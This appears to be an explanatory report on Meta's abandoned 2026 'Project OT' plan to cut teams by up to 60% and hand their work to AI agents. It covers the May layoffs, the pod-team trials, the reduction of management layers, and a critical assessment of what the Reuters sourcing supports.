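# Meta's abandoned 2026 plan to replace staff with AI agents (Project OT)

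## Meta's workforce and its use of AI before the plan

Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, was Meta's 2026 plan to have AI agents take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees and to cut staff in two rounds, in May and November. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called off planning for the November round on the night of 19 May. Meta carried out the first round the next day, laying off 10% of its staff. Reuters made Zuckerberg's decision public on 26 August in its investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).

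Most of what outsiders know about the plan's details comes from that one Reuters investigation, which drew on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Its account of the cancellation relies on a single document. According to Politis' summary of the Reuters findings, *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta has since confirmed that Project OT existed and that the most drastic scenarios would have cut some teams by up to 60%. The company denies that it ever meant to cut 60% of its entire workforce.

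Reuters could not determine what prompted Zuckerberg's reversal, although headlines made the reason seem much clearer. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, attributed the trouble to AI that "wasn't good enough". Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, wrote that Meta cancelled the second round when its agents "underdelivered".

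### The company and its headcount

Advertising brought in nearly 98% of Meta's $201.0 billion revenue in 2025 (Meta, 2026). On an average day that December, 3.58 billion people used at least one of the company's apps. Its Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, took in $2.2 billion over the year and lost $19.2 billion. The company as a whole still made an operating profit of $83.3 billion, and it ended the year with 78,865 employees.

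On 9 November 2022, Zuckerberg (2022) told staff in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* that the company would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce. He explained that online commerce had boomed at the start of the pandemic and that he had increased investment because he expected the boom to last. Commerce then returned to its earlier trend, and a weak economy, more competition and a loss of the data that Meta uses to target ads pushed revenue well below his expectations. "I got this wrong," he wrote. He did not give AI doing employees' work as a reason for the cuts. He mentioned AI mainly as an area for investment, as Meta was moving resources to areas that included its system for recommending posts to users.

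DW's *Facebook parent company Meta to cut further 10,000 jobs* (2023) reported that four months later he announced another 10,000 layoffs and said that 5,000 vacancies would stay empty. If the first 11,000 layoffs were 13% of the company, Meta had about 85,000 employees before the cuts, and the combined 21,000 layoffs come to roughly the 25% that Reuters gives. According to an internal document that Reuters saw, one human-resources executive projected that Project OT's cuts would be as big or bigger.

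After the cuts Meta hired again:

| End of year | Employees | Change on year before | Annual revenue | Change on year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 86,482 | +20% | $116.6 billion | −1% |
| 2023 | 67,317 | −22% | $134.9 billion | +16% |
| 2024 | 74,067 | +10% | $164.5 billion | +22% |
| 2025 | 78,865 | +6% | $201.0 billion | +22% |

Meta's reported headcount for 2022 still included most of the 11,000 people it had laid off that November (Meta, 2023), so the number of employees who were staying was somewhere above 75,000. Meta (2024) reported that the layoffs were complete by the end of 2023, and over the next two years the company added about 11,500 people net. Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that this took headcount back to its 2022 level, and wondered what the point of the layoffs had been. That comparison is imprecise, because headcount at the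 end of 2025 was still 9% below the reported 2022 figure and exceeded the 2022 level only if the laid-off employees are excluded.

Meta planned to hire for a different mix of jobs than it had cut. The 2022 layoffs fell disproportionately on recruiters, while the planned hires included technical staff in areas such as infrastructure, generative AI and the systems that generate ad revenue (Meta, 2025).

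Zuckerberg made the first cuts when revenue was shrinking. Over the next three years, revenue grew by 72%, and Meta ended the period with fewer people than it had reported at the start. Its leaders therefore went into 2026 having once cut a quarter of the staff and then seen the business thrive. This experience is the obvious precedent for Project OT, though nobody has shown that it shaped the plan. Shrinking revenue was no longer a reason to cut staff, because sales were growing fast, though spending on data centres was growing faster.

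Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, made a newer argument for small teams in October 2025, when Meta moved to cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit while still hiring for the group that builds its large language models. In a memo explaining the cuts, quoted in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025), Wang wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would carry more weight. This argument is about coordination and, if it holds, does not depend on AI tools.

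### Chatbots and agents

Meta's staff had AI tools at work long before Project OT. Fortune (2023) described internal chatbots and a productivity assistant called Metamate that could perform tasks.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with software tools, such as writing and submitting code, rather than only answering a question. Its language model writes a command, for instance to open a file or run a test. A surrounding program executes the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command, until the task is done or the agent gets stuck. An engineer who pastes an error message into a chatbot gets a suggested fix, but still has to open the file, change the line, run the tests, and return to the chatbot if they fail. An agent can carry out those steps and return a finished piece of code.

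That saves a good deal of labour, but the engineer sees fewer of the intermediate steps, and the agent needs permission to act on real systems.

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, made a similar distinction when she described a product for shops in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta's "Business AIs" were chatbots that answered customers' questions on topics such as whether a product was available. The company planned to extend them during 2026 so that they could also help people "get things done" inside WhatsApp, which would bring them closer to being agents.

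### How a code change reaches users

Much of the evidence on whether agents helped Meta consists of counts of code changes, which Meta's engineers call "diffs". A code change is one submitted alteration to a company's software, and it may or may not give users anything new.

Suppose a product manager asks for a button on Facebook's website that hides a group's posts for a day. An engineer, or an agent working for one, writes the code, tests it and submits it for colleagues to review. Meta (2022) explained that its engineers often submit a stack of diffs at once, which is a series of small changes that each build on the one before. Reviewers can then discuss each change separately and keep the tidying of old code apart from new behaviour. The button might take three diffs: one to reorganise some existing code, one to store the user's choice and one to draw the button on the page. Meta would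 count this single feature as three code changes, and many other code changes never lead to a feature.

Once reviewers approve a change, it joins the shared code, and automated systems rebuild and test the software. For phone apps, this means building every app that the change could affect, according to *Rapid release at massive scale*, an older Facebook post. Release then happens in stages. In the process the post described, a change to the website went first to the company's own staff, then to 2% of production (the servers that handle real users) and finally to all of it. Engineers could also turn a feature off with a switch, without removing its code, so the new button could be on every server for weeks before any user saw it.

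Most releases at Meta happen without human intervention. *Conveyor*, by Grubic, Wang and colleagues, described the tool that manages more than 30,000 release pipelines at the company. Among pipelines for services that run in containers, a standard way of packaging software, 97% were fully automatic. About 55% released every change to production as soon as it passed automated tests, and the other 42% released on a fixed schedule. According to @Scale (2021), the site of Meta's engineering conferences, the tool can first run a trial called a canary. It puts the new version in a test environment or on a small part of production and checks whether anything has got worse. The new version is then released gradually to the rest of production.

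An incident is a service failure or security problem serious enough for Meta to assign staff to fix it, and it can start at nearly any point on this path. The request itself may be unsafe, so that code written exactly as requested lets an intruder in. A reviewer with forty diffs to read may miss a flaw in one of them. Automated tests catch only what someone thought to test, and a trial on 2% of the servers will miss a fault that appears only under full load. Slow release also does damage. @Scale (2023) describes a widely publicised Facebook outage in 2014 that happened two months after a developer had committed the fix.

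Agents speed up writing code, but they don't necessarily speed up reading it or fixing it when something breaks. If engineers submit twice as many changes, Meta has to find more time for review, have people check each change less closely, or let software do the checking.

### What Meta's leaders said in January 2026

Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT at a retreat in Hawaii in January 2026. On Meta's quarterly earnings call on January 28, he and Li both talked about how AI was changing work inside the company.

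Zuckerberg expected 2026 to be the year AI "starts to dramatically change the way that we work". Meta was investing in what he called "AI-native tooling", raising the standing of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) and flattening its teams. He said on the call that Meta was starting to see "a single very talented person" accomplish projects that used to require big teams, but he named no project and did not say how often this had happened. His remark also covers only building something alone, which is different from keeping it running for three billion people.

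Li said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025, and that most of the growth came from engineers taking up coding agents, with a big jump in the fourth quarter. Among "power users" of the AI coding tools, output had risen 80% in a year. She expected growth to accelerate over the following half-year.

She did not say what Meta counted as output. If it counted code changes, the button that hides a group's posts would count as three, and an engineer who split the same work into six changes would look twice as productive. The 80% is also hard to interpret because power users select themselves, and the engineers most eager to use a new tool may well have been getting faster anyway. The 30% is an average over all engineers, so it avoids this selection problem, but it still depends on how Meta measured output.

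Even at face value, these gains fall well short of what the harshest scenarios in Project OT required. If each engineer produces 30% more, Meta can do the same engineering work with about 23% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.3). If every engineer matched the power users' 80% gain, Meta would need about 44% fewer. If a team is cut by 60%, each remaining person has to produce two and a half times as much as before, a rise of 150%, to maintain the team's output. Executives who took such a scenario seriously in January were therefore counting on agents to improve a lot quite soon, or on dropping some of the work or moving it elsewhere.

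Zuckerberg thought agents would bring large gains, but he was cautious about when. When Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether investors should expect meaningful progress by the end of the year, Zuckerberg answered that agents were "really starting to work" and that the people who used them well were already far more productive than those who did not. The trend seemed unmistakable to him, but he would not name a quarter in which it would show up across the company, and he said it was very hard to predict how organisations would end up working.

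He said he hoped Meta would "get a lot more done". Neither he nor Li mentioned layoffs, and the remark about flattening teams was the closest investors got to a hint of smaller ones. Li forecast that employee pay would be the second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because of new hires in AI and other priority areas.

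## The plan to cut some teams by up to 60%

In the same month as that earnings call, Meta's executives were planning to do much of the company's existing work with far fewer people. Under Project OT, smaller, "talent-dense" groups of staff would oversee the agents that took over their colleagues' work. Reuters based this description on one internal planning document and three people familiar with the project.

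Meta called the goal "AI native", meaning an organisation that builds its teams and workflows around AI tools and agents from the start. Arise News' *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* quotes a Project OT document: "AI-ready tools and agents interact, workflows are automated, new builds are AI-first."

An AI-native company would first work out which steps an agent can do, then assign people to the rest. A company can instead adopt AI by giving the tools to its existing teams without changing job titles, approval steps or team sizes. For example, a product manager, a designer and an engineer might each have handled part of the button that hides a group's posts for a day. In an AI-native team, one person might describe the button to an agent, let the agent write and test the code, and check the result. This reduces handovers, but it also leaves fewer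 people who know how the button works when it breaks.

### Why executives wanted smaller teams

At a staff meeting in July, Zuckerberg said that when planning started in January and February, Meta's "top people" were worried that the company would not "move fast enough to adapt". He said executives were "super optimistic" then about tools like Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic (Reuters, quoted in Marneedi, 2026, *Zuckerberg 'Admits' Meta's Layoffs Were Ineffective*). The restructuring was going badly by July, so he had some reason to stress that others had pressed for speed, but his account fits what he and Li told investors in January about fast gains from coding agents.

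Gergely suspects the worry came from Zuckerberg's fear that a small company could do to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace. Myspace was the leading social network until Facebook overtook it in April 2008. It had about 800 employees, twice as many as Facebook. Over the next three years, it lost more than 40 million monthly visitors. Gergely concedes that the comparison is loose, since Myspace was a young company and Meta is one of the most valuable in the world. Such a fear would at least explain why Meta was in such a hurry despite record revenue.

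Meta told Reuters that Project OT was a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move employees into priority areas, such as producing training data for its AI models.

These aims call for different decisions. If Meta mainly wanted speed, it could have made teams smaller and used the spare people to start more projects. Saving money on staff requires people to leave the company. If Meta was short of people to produce training data, it had a reason to keep employees and move them to that work. Because Project OT combined all three aims, it is hard to tell from the size of a cut how much work Meta expected agents to take over.

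### Four ways to shrink a team

Meta had four ways to make a team smaller: layoffs, transfers to new units, closing vacancies, and pushing out people it believed were poor performers.

Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May, according to Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026).

Transfers shrink a team just as much as layoffs do, but the people keep their jobs. Meta moved about 7,000 employees that month. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) names two of the groups they joined, Applied AI Engineering and Agent Transformation Accelerator, both set up to develop AI agents that could carry out tasks on their own. Some staff said Meta had "drafted" them.

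Transfers had another advantage, which Zuckerberg later described in a June memo quoted in News Times' *Zuckerberg says Meta made mistakes in AI workforce shift* (2026). He wrote that creating new roles had "allowed us to shrink the size of teams", because Meta could move some people back if it had made mistakes. That is a sensible hedge for a company unsure how much agents can do, since a transferred engineer can return within weeks, while one who was laid off may by then work for a competitor.

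Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, told staff that the company closed 6,000 open roles as part of the spring restructuring. Closing a vacancy puts no employee out of work, but the team loses help it was expecting.

Meta had already cut about 5% of its staff in early 2025, choosing those with the lowest ratings. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg told managers he wanted to make sure Meta had the "strongest talent" and could "bring new people in". Those cuts were meant to make room for replacements, whereas a plan to make teams smaller would presumably have left many of the vacated jobs unfilled.

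Suppose, for example, that a team has 20 positions, 18 of them filled. A 60% cut would leave it with eight people. Meta could reach that number by closing the two vacancies, transferring five people, pushing out one poor performer and laying off four. The team would lose 60% of its positions, but only five of its 18 employees, or 28%, would lose their jobs.

The remaining eight still have to do the team's old work, or Meta has to drop some of it. The plan would have cut more positions from teams than people from Meta, so counting job losses understates how much work it would have required agents to do.

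### "Irreplaceable Talent"

If Meta ran a product with only a handful of people, it would matter a lot who they were. An engineer who leaves a team of four takes away a quarter of its staff, compared with a fifteenth on a team of 15, and may be the only person who understands some part of the system.

Meta's human resources department created a tool to identify what it called "Irreplaceable Talent", according to TechSpot. One of its categories was a hypothetical "10X Performer". The label echoes an old Silicon Valley idea that the best programmers are ten times as productive as ordinary ones. Neither TechSpot nor Arise News gives the criteria for either label or the number of employees who met them.

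If Meta had identified top performers by how much code they submitted, it would have rewarded people who let agents produce a lot of code that others had to review. An engineer who prevents failures or talks a team out of a bad feature may submit very little code. Managers might notice this work, but the plan also called for fewer layers of management.

Meta told Reuters that people, not AI, made its decisions on performance ratings and promotions. That answer does not cover how the company selected people for layoffs or how it used the talent tool.

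According to people familiar with the planning, Meta meant to spend some of the savings from job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers. 杨 reported in *Meta内部"K型分裂"加剧*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that pay for Meta's top AI executives and researchers could reach $100 million or more. Some staff were offered up to $500,000 in extra shares for staying.

If an average employee costs Meta $400,000 a year, a round number assumed only for this rough calculation, laying off 8,000 people would save $3.2 billion a year. A $100 million package spread over four years costs $25 million a year, about as much as 60 average employees, so the savings could pay for well over a hundred such packages. But they would cover only about 2.5% of Meta's 2026 spending on AI chips and other infrastructure, which TechSpot puts at $130 billion or more.

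The savings from the cuts would have fallen far short of paying for Meta's data centres. Part of the money would reportedly have gone from many employees to a few very highly paid ones, which complicates the idea that Meta wanted to replace labour with software.

### What 60% and 25% would have meant

The 60% figure, the most quoted number in the story, is the largest cut that executives explored for individual teams. Calculating a company-wide figure would require knowing how many people worked in the affected teams, the average cut, and how many of the people removed would have stayed at Meta in other jobs. None of these numbers is public.

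The human-resources projection of layoffs at least as big as the earlier 25% is the better guide to the overall scale. If every affected team had lost the full 60%, all of those people had left Meta, and no other team had lost anyone, the affected teams would have needed to contain about 42% of the workforce for the company to shrink by 25% (25 ÷ 60). If a third of the people removed had moved to other jobs at Meta instead, only 40% of each team would have left the company, and the affected teams would have needed to contain about 63% of the workforce (25 ÷ 40).

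Layoffs on the projected scale would have required very deep cuts across a large part of Meta or shallower cuts across nearly all of it. That makes the projection more alarming than the 60% figure, although it has received less attention.

No document gives a number for the November round. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta's leaders cancelled the round before working out how many people would lose their jobs. As an illustration, if the 8,000 people laid off in May were 10% of staff, the projected 25% would have been about 20,000 people, leaving about 12,000 to be cut in November. That is 50% more than in May and about one in six of the employees who remained.

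The answer changes a good deal with the assumed total:

| Assumed total layoffs for the year | People | Left for November after 8,000 in May |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the lower end of a March report by Reuters | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 25%, the lower end of the human-resources projection | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| The same number of people as in the 2022–23 cuts | 21,000 | 13,000 |
| 30–40%, Gergely's guess | 24,000–32,000 | 16,000–24,000 |

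The first row comes from an earlier Reuters story, which said Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its workforce. Politis notes that Meta dismissed the story at the time as "speculative". Gergely presents his range as a suspicion and cites no document for it.

All four rows assume that the total includes only layoffs. A much broader count could give a similar figure. In the spring Meta laid off about 8,000 people, transferred 7,000 and closed 6,000 vacancies, a total of 21,000 positions. It had 77,986 employees at the end of March, or about 84,000 positions with those vacancies, so by this count the first round had already reached 25%. The human-resources executive probably did not mean this, because Reuters describes the projection as one of layoffs. But "25%" in a headline could refer either to people leaving Meta or to positions removed from teams.

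### What the Reuters report rests on

Katie Paul reported the story for Reuters. She drew on interviews and scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*. Even so, some of the story's claims have much better support than others.

| Claim | Evidence that Reuters gives | Meta's reported position |
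|---|---|---|
| Project OT existed | Internal documents and people familiar with it | Confirmed |
| Agents would do much of the daily work under small groups of staff | One planning document and three unnamed people | Not addressed in its statement |
| Executives explored cuts of up to 60% to many teams | Two unnamed people | Confirmed as the most drastic scenarios for certain teams |
| Layoffs would match or exceed the earlier 25% | One internal document with one executive's projection | No specific reply reported |
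| There would be two rounds, in May and November | Internal planning documents | Confirmed |
| Meta would close vacancies | No separate source | Confirmed as part of the exercise |
| Meta would push out poor performers | No separate source | Not addressed in its statement |
| Savings would help pay top AI engineers | Unnamed people familiar with the planning | No specific reply reported |

The 60% figure at first had the weakest support of the main numbers. It came from two unnamed people, who may have had grievances at a time when many employees were furious with management. Meta's confirmation removes most of that doubt. Meta and Reuters' sources still differ over how many teams would have faced cuts, since the sources spoke of "many teams across Meta" and Meta speaks of certain teams.

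The 25% projection appears in a document, so there is little reason to doubt that somebody at Meta made it. But it was one executive's estimate for a second round whose size the company had not settled. It could have been the whole leadership's working assumption or an early guess that others thought too high.

Planning documents are good evidence of what people proposed and when, but weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg would have approved in November, after seeing six months of results.

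Other outlets have made the plan sound firmer than Reuters did. Reuters wrote that executives "explored" the 60% cuts, while TechSpot wrote that internal planning "called for" them. Politis attributes the figure to internal planning documents, although Reuters attributed it to two people. Gergely goes furthest, concluding that Meta aimed to lay off as many employees as possible without changing overall productivity. He relies partly on an internal slide that Reuters obtained, in which teams of three to five people with AI tools did the work of 10 to 20.

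The slide is good evidence that Meta had very small teams in mind, but it does not show where the 60% came from. Going from ten people to five is a 50% cut, and going from 20 to three is an 85% cut, so many targets would fit. The slide also does not show what would happen to the people taken off the team.

Bloomberg's reporting supports some of the broad outline independently of Reuters. Two days before the May layoffs, *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) described a memo from Gale that Bloomberg's journalists had reviewed. She told staff that the new structure would be "flatter", with "smaller teams", and that Meta believed this would make employees more productive and their work more rewarding. Meta had therefore told staff by May that teams would be smaller, but not how small executives had considered making them, or that a human-resources executive had projected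 layoffs of 25% or more.

### Meta's reply

Meta did not call the Reuters investigation false. In its statement, which Arise News prints at length, the company said it had asked some teams to carry out a "scenario planning exercise" during the restructuring, looking at the possible effects of redeploying people, closing open roles and making cuts. The exercise led Meta to move thousands of employees to priority work on newly established teams. Meta added that it had not gone ahead with every scenario and that "it was never assumed we would".

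Meta also told Reuters that the scenarios had always included the option of moving people to other jobs. It said several major units were outside the exercise, but would not say which units were in it. Meta denied planning to cut its whole workforce by 60%, which Reuters had not alleged.

Much of this is reasonable. Large companies model cuts that they never make, and a manager who has to plan for 20%, 40% and 60% reductions learns which work the team most needs to keep. The highest number in such an exercise is the largest cut executives were willing to consider, and a poor forecast of what they would do.

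But Meta concedes in its reply that it considered cutting some teams by as much as 60%, that one aim was to reduce costs, and that it was contemplating a second round. The reply shows that Project OT was more than a rumour or one executive's private idea.

Meta's statement about not carrying out every scenario is also less informative than it seems. If a team models three sizes of cut, Meta can carry out only one, so the statement would be true whether its leaders favoured the mildest scenario or the harshest. The company has not said which they favoured.

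The point about redeployment is stronger. In May, Meta transferred nearly as many people as it laid off, and Reuters reported that some employees would be offered roles in new units. A 60% cut to a team may therefore not have meant unemployment for 60% of its members. But those who stayed would still have had to manage without their former colleagues, whether those colleagues had left Meta or were producing training data in another unit.

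The excluded units are harder to interpret. If they employed half of Meta's staff, a 25% layoff across the company would have meant cutting the other half by 50%, which would be extraordinarily large even over two rounds. The excluded units may have been smaller, or Meta may have planned ordinary layoffs in them without scenario planning. The human-resources projection may also have been too high. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by naming the units.

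The largest gap in Meta's reply concerns AI. Meta talks about costs, team structures and transfers, but in the statement that Arise News prints, it neither confirms nor denies that agents were supposed to do much of the staff's daily work. The evidence for that claim is still one planning document, three unnamed people, the line about automated workflows, and Zuckerberg's later remarks about his executives' optimism. This evidence is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show how much of a 60% cut Meta expected agents to make up for, or how much work it was prepared to stop doing.

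Some engineering units had already shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May through layoffs and transfers, TechSpot reports, though Shanklin notes that Meta presented the most aggressive cuts only as possibilities. To reach a total cut of 60% in a unit that had already lost 30%, Meta would have had to remove about 43% of the remaining staff.

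## The trials of small teams with fewer managers

In 2025, before its executives drew up Project OT, Meta began trying out teams of three to five people, which it called pods. These were the teams on the slide that Reuters obtained.

### From Singapore to the "AI-Native Playbook"

In 2025 Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, visited Asia and admired how startups there had built their organisation charts around AI. Gergely quotes Reuters, which attributes this to three people familiar with the trips. Meta's executives also commissioned research into how AI startups organise themselves and set up pilot projects to work out what being "AI native" would mean at Meta.

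Gleit instead emphasized employees' own ideas when she spoke to Reuters in June 2026. According to The Next Web, she said that she had spent a good deal of time at Meta's Singapore office, that its way of working had given ideas to some American teams, and that many of the ideas were bottom-up. She had a reason to stress this in June, when many employees were angry about changes that management had imposed. But she may well be right about where the ideas came from, and the anger doesn't contradict her, since engineers can enjoy working in small teams and still object to losing colleagues to create them.

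Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, started the best-documented pilot in 2025. It had five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer, for a total of 15 to 20 people. Archibong expected each pod to build prototypes in four-week sprints, whereas Meta's product teams normally planned six months ahead. In an internal post quoted by Arise News, he compared this to the fast break in basketball, in which a team attacks before the other side can get back to defend and so gets "more shots – and better ones".

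An ordinary six-month planning cycle fits about six sprints. If each of the five pods built one prototype per sprint, together they could try about 30 ideas in that time. Each idea would take one pod only about a month to try, so the company could accept most of them failing.

By October, Meta had circulated an internal post called the "AI-Native Playbook", which urged other teams to adopt the model. Pods would replace the larger product teams of specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and Meta would remove layers of middle management. "Agent-assisted analysis" would set each day's priorities.

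This was about three months before the retreat in Hawaii. By January, Meta had already described a smaller kind of team in writing, so Zuckerberg and his executives did not have to invent one. Project OT seems to have added the larger scale and the layoffs.

A much bigger trial followed in 2026 in Reality Labs, the headset and glasses division. The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* describes an internal memo, first reported by Business Insider, under which about 1,000 people in a developer tools department would become "AI Builders", "AI Pod Leads" or "AI Org Leads". The memo's stated goal was a major jump in productivity and product quality. It leaked in a week when Meta had laid off hundreds of people, according to daily.dev's *Meta Implements Further Layoffs According to a Leaked Company Memo*.

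Putting people into pods does not by itself remove any jobs. A department of 1,000 people could form 250 pods of four and keep everyone, but they would then be working on many more projects. Erik Meijer, a former engineering director at Meta quoted in Daily AI News, argued that the company's users could not absorb ten times as many new features, so the logical alternative was to employ fewer people. His argument is plausible for features that people see, but weaker for work such as improving ad targeting or reducing server costs, which users do not have to absorb.

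By June 2026 at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted pods. This figure doesn't measure how many employees worked in pods, since a unit might have 50 people or many more. Meta told Reuters that teams had tested different ways of becoming more agile. The use of pods continued after Zuckerberg called off the plan for a second round of layoffs on 19 May.

### Builders, pod leads and unit heads

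The new structure had three levels. Builders, at the bottom, took on whatever the product needed, so an engineer might do some of the design. A pod lead ran their daily work but had no formal authority as a manager. A unit head, a senior leader above the pod leads, was responsible for 30 to 50 people. Meta called this a "village approach" in an internal announcement.

A unit of 30 people in pods of five has six pods, and a unit of 50 in pods of three has about 17. The head of a 40-person unit with pods of four oversees ten pods.

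Will Larson's *An Elegant Puzzle*, a book on engineering management, recommends six to eight engineers per manager, according to *Book notes & reflections*. By that rule, a unit of 40 needs five to seven managers, but under the village approach it had one. A manager with fewer than six engineers becomes more of a technical lead, which is roughly what Meta wanted a pod lead to be.

Half-hour meetings with each of 50 people would take a unit head 25 hours a week, compared with three and a half hours for Larson's manager of seven.

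Suppose one pod wants to add the button that hides a group's posts for a day, and another pod wants something else in the same place on the page. Two conventional managers could settle this themselves, but pod leads who can't persuade each other have to wait for a unit head, who may oversee a dozen other pods.

Performance reviews are even harder, because the unit head who has authority over ratings sees much less of each builder's work than the pod lead, who sees it every day but has no formal say. One employee whom Meta had assigned to run a pod complained internally about getting no manager training and "not getting access to ratings & manager tools", according to TechSpot.

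Meta expected software to fill part of this gap. Human-resources staff and "AI systems" were to support the unit heads, but Meta declined to tell Reuters what those systems were. In the Reality Labs trial, according to Daily AI News, managers were to use AI to help with performance reviews. This is compatible with Meta's assurance that people decide ratings and promotions. But a unit head with 50 reviews to write, and little first-hand knowledge of most of the people, would have to rely heavily on whatever summaries the software produced.

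### A pod of four and the 60% figure

Archibong's larger pods had four people, three engineers and a designer. Replacing a team of ten with one of these pods would shrink it by 60%, the plan's most famous number. Executives may have taken that number from the pods, and Gergely treats the pods and the plan as one policy.

The link between pod size and the 60% cut is an inference, and the numbers match only for the smallest of the old teams. A 60% cut to a team of 20 leaves eight people, too many for one pod but enough for two pods of four. If executives based the cut on pod size, they must have expected the larger teams to become two pods each. They may equally have started from a savings target and found that pods fitted it.

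### What a four-week prototype can show

Meta has published no results from Archibong's pilot, and retellings of the Reuters investigation describe how it was set up but give no results. His post shows that he hoped to explore more ideas at lower cost and with more realistic prototypes. Meta could have tested this by counting the prototypes, working out what they cost and checking how many became products.

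Good results on those measures would still have revealed little about whether a pod can run a large live service. The real button has to work for billions of people, not just the few who try a prototype. It has to work on old phones and in many languages, and keep working when another team changes the code underneath it, and somebody has to fix it when it breaks at night. Most of these problems appear months after the first version, well after a four-week sprint has ended.

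The pilot pods also worked inside a company of conventional teams, which presumably kept the servers, login systems and shared code running for them. Meta would lose some of that support if it turned the other teams into pods too, and a 20-person pilot could not show how much that loss would matter.

Meta moved quickly from the trial to the recommendation. Even if Archibong started his pods on the first working day of 2025, they would have had time for only about ten sprints before October.

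A better test would have given some pods full responsibility for a live service for a year, including night-time repairs, and compared them with conventional teams running similar services. The 11 units that had adopted pods by June could have supplied such evidence. But Meta was also laying people off, transferring others and submitting far more AI-written code in those months, so it would be hard to trace a unit's failure to the size of its teams.

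Zuckerberg came closest to giving a verdict at the staff meeting in July, when he said that the company's bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", according to the Reuters report that Marneedi quotes. He was talking about the restructuring as a whole, so the remark is weak evidence about pods in particular, but it suggests that six months after the retreat he had no striking success to show his staff.

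### How small can a team be?

The best argument for pods is that people in small teams spend less time coordinating. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a pod of four has six. Wang made the same point when he cut Meta's AI unit in 2025.

Smaller teams shift some of the coordination from within teams to between them, though. A unit of 40 people in four teams of ten has 180 pairs of people within teams and six pairs of teams. The same 40 people in ten pods of four have 60 pairs within pods and 45 pairs of pods. The total falls from 186 to 105, but a much larger share is between groups, where only the unit head has the authority to settle a dispute.

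Gergely Orosz partly agrees with Meta. He thinks the company is probably right that engineering teams at startups are getting much smaller, and that a small team can work better if its members are very senior, know their field extremely well and no longer care much about professional growth. His newsletter also mentions an HR software startup with 70 engineers that puts one engineer in charge of each project and is happy with the results.

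But those startups were small to begin with, or grew slowly, and they never carried out mass layoffs. Most of the people who built their software are still there. Meta would have handed systems that teams of 10 to 20 had built to whichever three to five people remained. Gergely says he talked to teams at Meta that lost critical knowledge when the company reassigned their key engineers, and that some teams struggled with their workload after cuts of 30% to 40%.

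He is not a neutral observer. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (June 2026), he had accused the company's leaders of destroying a successful engineering culture, and unhappy engineers are probably more likely to write to him. But his practical objections can be checked without trusting his sources.

Absences disrupt small teams more. In a team of 10 to 20, three people can be away and work goes on more or less as usual, whereas a pod of five is down to two. If each person is away on 10% of working days, independently of the others, at least half of a pod of four will be missing on about 5% of days, or 13 working days a year. At least half of a team of ten will be missing on less than one day in two years. Real absences cluster around holidays, so both figures are too low, but the gap would remain large.

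Night-time repairs are a bigger problem. Companies that run live services keep an engineer on call to respond whenever an automatic alert reports a fault. Gergely says a healthy rota needs at least six engineers if the one on call is to concentrate on alerts and on keeping systems stable. With six, each engineer is on call for about nine weeks a year. In a pod with three engineers, each is on call for about 17 weeks, and a third of the pod's engineering time goes on alerts. Meta could add the designer to the rota, since everyone is a builder, but the new title would not give the designer the skills to trace a database fault.

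Two or three pods could share a rota so that it had enough people. Engineers would then have to learn the other pods' software well enough to repair it under pressure, which would use up some of the time that smaller teams save.

Gergely's other objections concern ordinary work rather than emergencies. Engineers on larger teams have some spare time, which they use to help other teams or try out ideas, and junior engineers learn by working with many colleagues. In a pod, junior engineers would spend most of their time with AI tools, and he doubts that they would learn good judgment from them. A company could ignore this for a year or two and then run short of the experienced people small teams depend on.

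Pods therefore seem useful for exploring new products but risky for maintaining existing ones. Archibong's pilot tested them on exploring new products. Project OT also needed them to work for maintenance, because most of Meta's revenue comes from existing services.

### Managers leave, then Meta asks for some back

Meta had been reducing its number of managers since 2023, when it asked many managers and directors to take jobs without direct reports or leave. Meta called this "flattening", according to Tronco (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*. The layoffs of May 2026 again affected managers disproportionately. IBTimes UK's *Managers Who Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff Forced to Switch* describes how some of those who remained had to become individual contributors. Fewer managers oversaw larger groups.

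The "smaller teams" that Gale, the head of human resources, promised staff that month were the groups that worked together each day. These groups got smaller even though more people reported to each manager.

André Spicer, an academic who studies organisations, told Fortune (2026) in March that flat structures work best among experts. He thought software engineering was a good candidate because engineers coordinate with their peers and share professional norms. He warned that even there, managers can become swamped and burn out, and less experienced employees get overlooked. He expected removing layers of management to save money in the short term but cause problems in the medium term.

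By June, Meta was proposing to cap managers at about 20 direct reports, down from 50, as one of several measures to improve morale, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*. The lower cap would raise the minimum number of managers per 1,000 employees from 20 to about 50. Meta had just laid off or reassigned many of the people who could have filled those jobs.

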